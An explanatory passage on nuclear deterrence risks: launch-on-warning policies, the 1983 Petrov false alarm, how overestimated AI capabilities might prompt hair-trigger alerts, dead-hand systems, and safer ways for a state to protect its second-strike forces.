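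Launch on warning is a quicker but more dangerous response. Under this policy, a state fires its missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. Its silos no longer have to survive the attack, but its leaders have only minutes to recognise a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. If launch on warning raised the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war from 0.1% to 1%, the chance over 20 years would rise from about 2% to 18%.

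*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to use AI in their nuclear forces in dangerous ways. It also describes an early "hype" period for new technologies, when people overestimate how well the technologies work. A government could therefore put its missiles on hair-trigger alert because of an enemy capability that had been claimed in speeches and company announcements but did not exist.

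Other responses would also make retaliation more certain but accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that states might let more people order a launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to the Modern War Institute. Even driving mobile launchers faster to make them harder to hit raises the risk of a crash.

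The Modern War Institute article notes that doubt about the nuclear balance may encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but may also make a first strike less tempting. An attacker has reason to wait if it might have missed some launchers, though a defender unsure whether its launchers are still hidden has reason to prepare as if they had been found. Decoys, quieter submarines and spare cables would reassure the defender without reducing its time to decide, whereas launch on warning makes its safety depend on sensors that might be wrong.
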